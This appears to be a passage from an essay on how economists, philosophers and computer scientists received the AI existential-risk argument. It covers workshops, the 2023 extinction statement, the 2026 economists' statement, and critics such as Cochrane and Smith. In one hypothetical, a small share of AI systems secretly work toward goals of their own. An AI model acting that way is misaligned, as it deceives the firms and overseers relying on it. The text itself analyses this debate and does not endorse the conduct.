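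Building separate institutions may have helped the argument develop but slowed its spread. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. People who discuss AI risk mainly on forums may miss objections that economists publish only in journals.

### Who cites the main works

Citations could show which fields have noticed the argument, but hardly anyone has counted them by field. No such count seems to exist for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* or for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". "Concrete Problems" is well known among people who map AI safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used it as one of 11 papers from which they traced others, and Roytburg and Miller drew their safety keywords from surveys built around its five problems. Because both studies used the paper to help define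 the field, neither can independently measure its influence there.

The closest thing to a citation study is *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), which covers catastrophic risks in general. Jehn, Engler and colleagues grouped 3,437 documents from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, by how many references they shared. The ten resulting clusters correspond to major risks rather than academic disciplines. A small set of authors wrote many of the articles, and Jehn and colleagues recommend building more connections to neighbouring fields.

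At the end of May 2026, RePEc, a database of economics research, listed about 17 works that cited Jones's paper on growth and extinction, counting different versions of the same work once. Growiec wrote or co-wrote three of them, and another economist, Yongheng Hu, wrote three more about the data economy. Only about four have titles that concern extinction, superintelligence or the control of very advanced AI. The others are on subjects such as jobs, pricing, news and public finance.

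The titles don't show whether these works use Jones's equations, mention him in passing or dispute his assumptions. RePEc is also the wrong place to look for philosophers or computer scientists who cite him.

To find out how each field received these works, someone would have to read the passages that cite them and record whether the author uses, mentions or disputes the argument. A random sample of 100 citing works from each field would be enough to estimate the share that dispute the argument to within about ten percentage points.

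## Workshops and joint statements across the disciplines

Researchers who never cite one another may still attend the same meeting or sign the same statement. Organisers choose whom to ask and how to word the question, so the document depends on those choices as well as on what participants believe.

### AI researchers consider the long term

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, formed a panel on the long-term future of AI. It met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 2009. Horvitz told the New York Times that computer scientists had to respond to talk of superintelligent machines running out of control. Nearly all of the panel's roughly two dozen members were AI researchers, and three of them (Dietterich, Etzioni and Ng) later publicly criticised alarm about AI. The panel's interim report was sceptical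 overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but it called for more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

AI researchers had set the question themselves, so these doubts can't have been a reaction to an outsider's vocabulary. But the researchers were judging the technology of 2009, and some of them seem to have become more concerned since. Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as did at least four other members.

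The Future of Life Institute held a broader meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the charity the year before. It invited AI researchers from universities and companies, along with people who worked on economics, law and ethics, but did not admit reporters. The organisers asked what research would help society gain the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. In the open letter that followed, the signers called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". An attached list of research priorities began with AI's effects on the economy and covered the control of far more capable machines in a later section.

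Thousands of people, including Yann LeCun, signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, part of which it used to fund 37 research projects. Thomas Dietterich led one of them, on detecting anomalies and explaining what AI systems do. He later declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought its questions were alarmist. The letter is good evidence of support for safety research, but people could sign it without fearing extinction, so it is weak evidence that computer scientists accepted the AI risk argument.

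Two years later the institute gathered more than 100 people at Asilomar. Most worked on AI, but the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the philosophers Bostrom and Chalmers also came. The participants discussed draft principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. One principle is that catastrophic or existential risks from AI require planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is impossible can agree, because they would put its expected impact at zero. The 90% rule favoured conditional principles like this one, since many participants would have rejected a principle that committed them to a particular probability.

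### A fellowship for philosophers

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, paid about a dozen philosophers to spend several months working on questions about advanced AI. It asked them for research rather than a joint document, and they came to different conclusions. Gallow criticised the case for instrumental convergence, Thornley worked on the shutdown problem, and Simon Goldstein later co-wrote the paper on humanity's "survival stories".

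The fellowship is therefore good evidence that time and money can get philosophers to work on AI risk, and Gallow's paper shows that the Center did not pay only for agreement. The fellowship is weaker evidence of the profession's interest, because the fellows had applied to spend months in San Francisco studying the subject, and philosophers who dismissed AI risk were unlikely to do that.

### Three meetings of economists

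Economists began their own series in September 2017, when the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organisation, held a conference on the economics of AI in Toronto. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the resulting volume dealt mostly with narrow systems that excel at specific tasks. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had won the Nobel prize in economics, went further and told the audience that computers would eventually do almost everything people can do. This was a strong version of the AI risk argument's first claim, but he drew no conclusion about danger.

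When a group met at Asilomar in March 2024, the subject had become transformative AI. The meeting contributed to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal. The three economists thank the participants without naming them, and take their definition of transformative AI from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that also commissioned Carlsmith's report. Here economists adopted a term from people worried about AI risk. Karnofsky had defined it by the size of the change to society, not by any feature of the machine.

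Two of the draft's 16 questions are about safety, and four are about growth. One safety question is how to balance the economic benefits of AI against its risks, including existential ones. The other is what economists can contribute to aligning AI with social preferences. In the published version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), safety risks are one of nine "Grand Challenges". The agenda has since appeared in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, so it has also reached computer scientists.

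The same three economists organised the NBER conference at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025. The programme gave each paper 20 minutes, followed by 10 minutes for an invited critic and 20 for questions. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft supported the event.

### What the authors had to assume

Brynjolfsson opened the 2025 conference by repeating the organisers' unusual instruction to the authors. They were to "suspend disbelief", assume that transformative AI exists, and work out what it would mean for their own area of economics. His example of such AI was what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems that match or surpass the world's brightest people at almost all thinking tasks and work 10 to 100 times faster.

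The instruction kept the discussion from stalling over whether such systems were likely. It also prevented authors from assuming that AI will stop improving, as some of the forecasts Cunningham compared effectively do. Pascual Restrepo, one of the authors, concluded that wages would approach the cost of the computing power needed to do a worker's job, and that labour's share of national income would fall towards zero.

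Both could happen while people still have jobs. To use invented figures, suppose the computing power to replace one worker costs $3,000 a year, so nobody will pay a worker more than that. If 160 million people work, they earn $480 billion in total, or 1.6% of an output of $30 trillion. If machines then raise output to $300 trillion and wages stay the same, the workers' share falls to 0.16%.

Other authors reached conclusions that economists would rarely consider about ordinary software. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued that AI could make central planning more efficient than markets, which would make control of the AI very important. Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet showed how AI that passes on information perfectly could leave people with too little reason to produce any.

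But an author could follow the conference's instruction without believing its premise, for example by writing a careful chapter about a country of geniuses while privately giving it a 2% chance of existing by 2050. The conference did not record such probabilities. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave even the survey's rapid scenario only a 14% chance by 2030. No comparison group of economists received an open-ended invitation, so we can't tell how many would have chosen the same topics without the instruction.

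The organisers also asked authors to assume only the first step of the AI risk argument. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's chapter describes AI as "genius on demand", limited mainly, in the organisers' summary, by how slowly managers reorganise work. Among the 16 chapters, Hadfield and Koh's considers agents whose goals nobody can be sure of, and Jones's puts a price on existential risk without modelling how the catastrophe would happen. The organisers could have added a second assumption, such as that one genius in a hundred secretly works towards a goal of its own. Economists would then have had to ask whether firms would notice, and whether firms using such systems would gain or lose ground to competitors.

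Agrawal and colleagues suggest that other chapters make Jones's concern more credible, because market concentration, concentrated decision-making and a collapse of information are all ways transformative AI could go catastrophically wrong. These harms could be serious, but none requires an AI system with unintended goals, and people might be able to reverse them, so an economist could accept all three and still reject the AI risk argument.

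NBER rules also barred the authors from recommending policies. When the organisers wanted to call for action, they had to do it elsewhere.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many prominent scientists, executives and public figures had signed it. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers, as well as philosophers, economists, lawyers and climate scientists. The Center confirmed signatures by email or in person.

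The organisers gave two reasons for keeping the text short. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted everyone to know how many experts shared that concern. In a forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics*, they said they hoped to make existential risk a more respectable subject. If they succeeded, some researchers may have started to speak openly about a worry they already had. A rise in publicly expressed concern after May 2023 would then overstate how many people had changed their minds.

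Few economists signed the statement. On the Center's published list, about 25 signers have philosophy in their job titles and only about eight have economics. Philosophers may have found the claim easier to accept, but the organisers also knew more of them. The Center was paying its philosophy fellows that spring, and at least four of them signed.

Signers of the statement could consistently think extinction from AI unlikely and still consider it as important as nuclear war. The philosopher David Wallace signed, although he had put the risk in Carlsmith's argument at about 2%. Dennett, who had once thought the internet deserved more attention, also signed, as did Railton, who had suggested that highly capable systems might turn out decent. The statement also doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so someone worried only about terrorists using AI could sign it.

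Gates and Burns had tested eight authors' introductions to AI safety on machine learning researchers, and all of those authors except Gates signed the 22-word statement. The researchers had liked Steinhardt's essays and disliked Carlsmith's talk, but both men agreed that the danger from AI deserves priority.

### A statement about the economy

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now*, published on 13 July 2026, was also a short text with many prominent signers, but its subject was the economy. It lists Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham as the organisers. The signers agreed that "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They said this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time, and could bring both "large-scale job displacement" and major gains in living standards. They called on economists, policymakers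 and technology leaders to study these changes and to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans". The text does not mention extinction, loss of control or systems with unintended goals.

More than 200 people signed the statement before publication, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within a week the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The signers ranged from Paul Krugman on the political left to Tyler Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson on the right. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare for AI's economic impact is closing fast* reports that Stiglitz and the former central banker Ben Bernanke also signed. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy* names LeCun and Bengio among the computer scientists who signed.

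Comparing the two lists gives this result for the organisers and four of the best-known signers:

| Person | Extinction statement, 2023 | "We Must Act Now", 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed |
| Erik Brynjolfsson | Signed | Organiser |
| Anton Korinek | Signed | Organiser |
| Ajay Agrawal | Not on the list | Organiser |
| Tom Cunningham | Not on the list | Organiser |
| Daron Acemoglu | Not on the list | Signed |
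| Tyler Cowen | Not on the list | Signed |
| Yann LeCun | Not on the list | Signed |

The press and the organisers named at least seven Nobel-winning economists among the 2026 signers: Acemoglu, Bernanke, Krugman, Stiglitz, Simon Johnson, Christopher Pissarides and Michael Spence. None of them is on the 2023 list, but they did not necessarily refuse to sign, because the Center may not have asked them and its published list may be incomplete. LeCun's position is clearer. He has dismissed such warnings as "doomism", and the Center noted in 2023 that no leaders from his employer, Meta, had signed.

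Even Bengio gave an economic and political reason for supporting the second statement. In the Associated Press's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), he asks for "collective, democratic choices" because market forces might leave most citizens behind. He had already made his view of extinction public, so his signature adds no new evidence about it.

### Cochrane, Acemoglu and the word "steer"

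John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, responded to the statement with "You must be kidding". He thinks AI may be one of the defining technologies of the age, but he objects that policymakers would have to steer something whose effects nobody yet understands. He is glad that no one tried to steer the steam engine.

In the Cato Institute podcast interview *AI must we act now*, Cochrane explains that economists normally justify regulation by identifying a market failure, showing that a rule would fix it, and then considering how the rule itself might go wrong. He thinks the signers did none of this. He considers job loss the wrong worry because machines also took work from farm workers and weavers while the economy created new jobs. He expects officials who approve AI models in advance to use that power for censorship, and established companies to use regulation to keep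 out competitors.

Acemoglu refused to sign the first draft of the statement and helped to revise it. He defended the statement by saying that good AI needs to complement people. He calls the industry's focus on artificial general intelligence "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", so he wants to redirect it. The economics blogger Noah Smith quotes Acemoglu's account in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* and guesses that Acemoglu contributed the part about steering.

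Smith declined to sign because he expected the organisers to propose specific policies later and did not want his name attached to them. He also argues that inventors can't know whether a technology will replace workers or help them. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power, and radiologists' salaries rose after Hinton predicted that AI would replace them. This is a good objection to having a committee pick inventions, but it is weaker against changes in incentives, because a government could stop taxing wages more heavily than machines without predicting what anyone will invent.

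Cochrane's demand that the signers identify a market failure is fair too, and it would be easier to meet for extinction than for jobs. A company that accepts a 1% chance of killing everyone imposes nearly all of that risk on people who are not its customers or shareholders. Economists call this an externality. The signers in 2026 did not make this argument, so Cochrane had no need to answer it.

He touches on the question when he compares AI with aircraft, which were dangerous at first and became safe as people fixed each problem. That comparison works if people can survive the accidents and learn from them. In making it, he assumes that the last step of the AI risk argument, a permanent loss of control, won't happen.

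The word "steer" also put off economists who otherwise had much in common with the organisers. Andrew McAfee, who has written books with Brynjolfsson, wrote in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* that he heard "more than a whiff of dirigisme" (state direction of the economy) in the word. He wrote his own version of the letter and kept the sentence about radically more powerful AI unchanged. Henderson, in *This is something*, found the word troubling and was disappointed that Cowen had signed.

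This is the clearest case in either statement of wording affecting who signed. Acemoglu refused one version and accepted another, while McAfee accepted the first sentence and refused the last. Both were responding to what the words committed them to. "Steer" expresses a claim about what governments and companies should do, so the dispute was about economic policy more than the danger of AI.

### Why the second list proves little about framing

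The warning about extinction and the 2026 statement about jobs make different claims, so economists' support for the second does not show that they came to accept the first. LeCun can expect AI to transform the economy and also expect engineers to keep it under control, and Acemoglu can fear for workers without believing that machines will seek power. Both could therefore sign in 2026 without changing their minds about extinction.

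AI also improved a great deal in the three years between the statements. Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that there had been "a notable change in the profession". *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Acemoglu, who once called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", now says recent advances have made him more worried about disruption in the near future. He still doubts that AI will advance as quickly as its promoters claim. A month after signing, he told Lichtenberg that giving in to fear was the worst possible response (*Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, 2026). By his own account, new evidence and the chance to revise the text both influenced him.

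The organisers differed as well. The Center for AI Safety exists to reduce large-scale risks from AI, whereas the four organisers in 2026 were economists with colleagues across the profession. Stiglitz had already written a chapter for the volume that three of them edited. An economist might sign a colleague's statement and ignore an identical one from a charity she had never heard of, so comparing the two lists of signatories can't separate the effect of what a statement said from the effect of who organised it.

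The 2026 text may also have been too mild to reveal much about anyone's beliefs. Karpf, in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*, asks which academic economist would deny that AI might improve, that this might affect the economy, and that economists should study it. He thinks the statement amounts to a request for research funding and gets its force from a dramatic title and famous names. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* raises the related concern that politicians will remember the urgency and forget the caveats. Karpf overstates his case slightly, since Cochrane, Smith and McAfee all found something to reject. But none of them rejected the claim that AI might become much more powerful, so a signature is weak evidence that economists have come to take that possibility more seriously.

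Both lists also contain only people who were willing to sign. The organisers have not said how many refused, so 200 signatures could have come from 220 requests or 2,000. Not signing also doesn't show that a person is unconcerned. Smith, who did not sign, regards AI as "a very severe security threat" and wants action on it.

The organisers could learn more by asking everyone who signed in 2026 whether they agree with the 2023 sentence, and publishing how many agreed, declined or didn't reply. Bengio, Brynjolfsson and Korinek have already answered. Agreement from Acemoglu or Krugman would be better evidence that economists accept the risk of extinction than their signatures on a statement about jobs.
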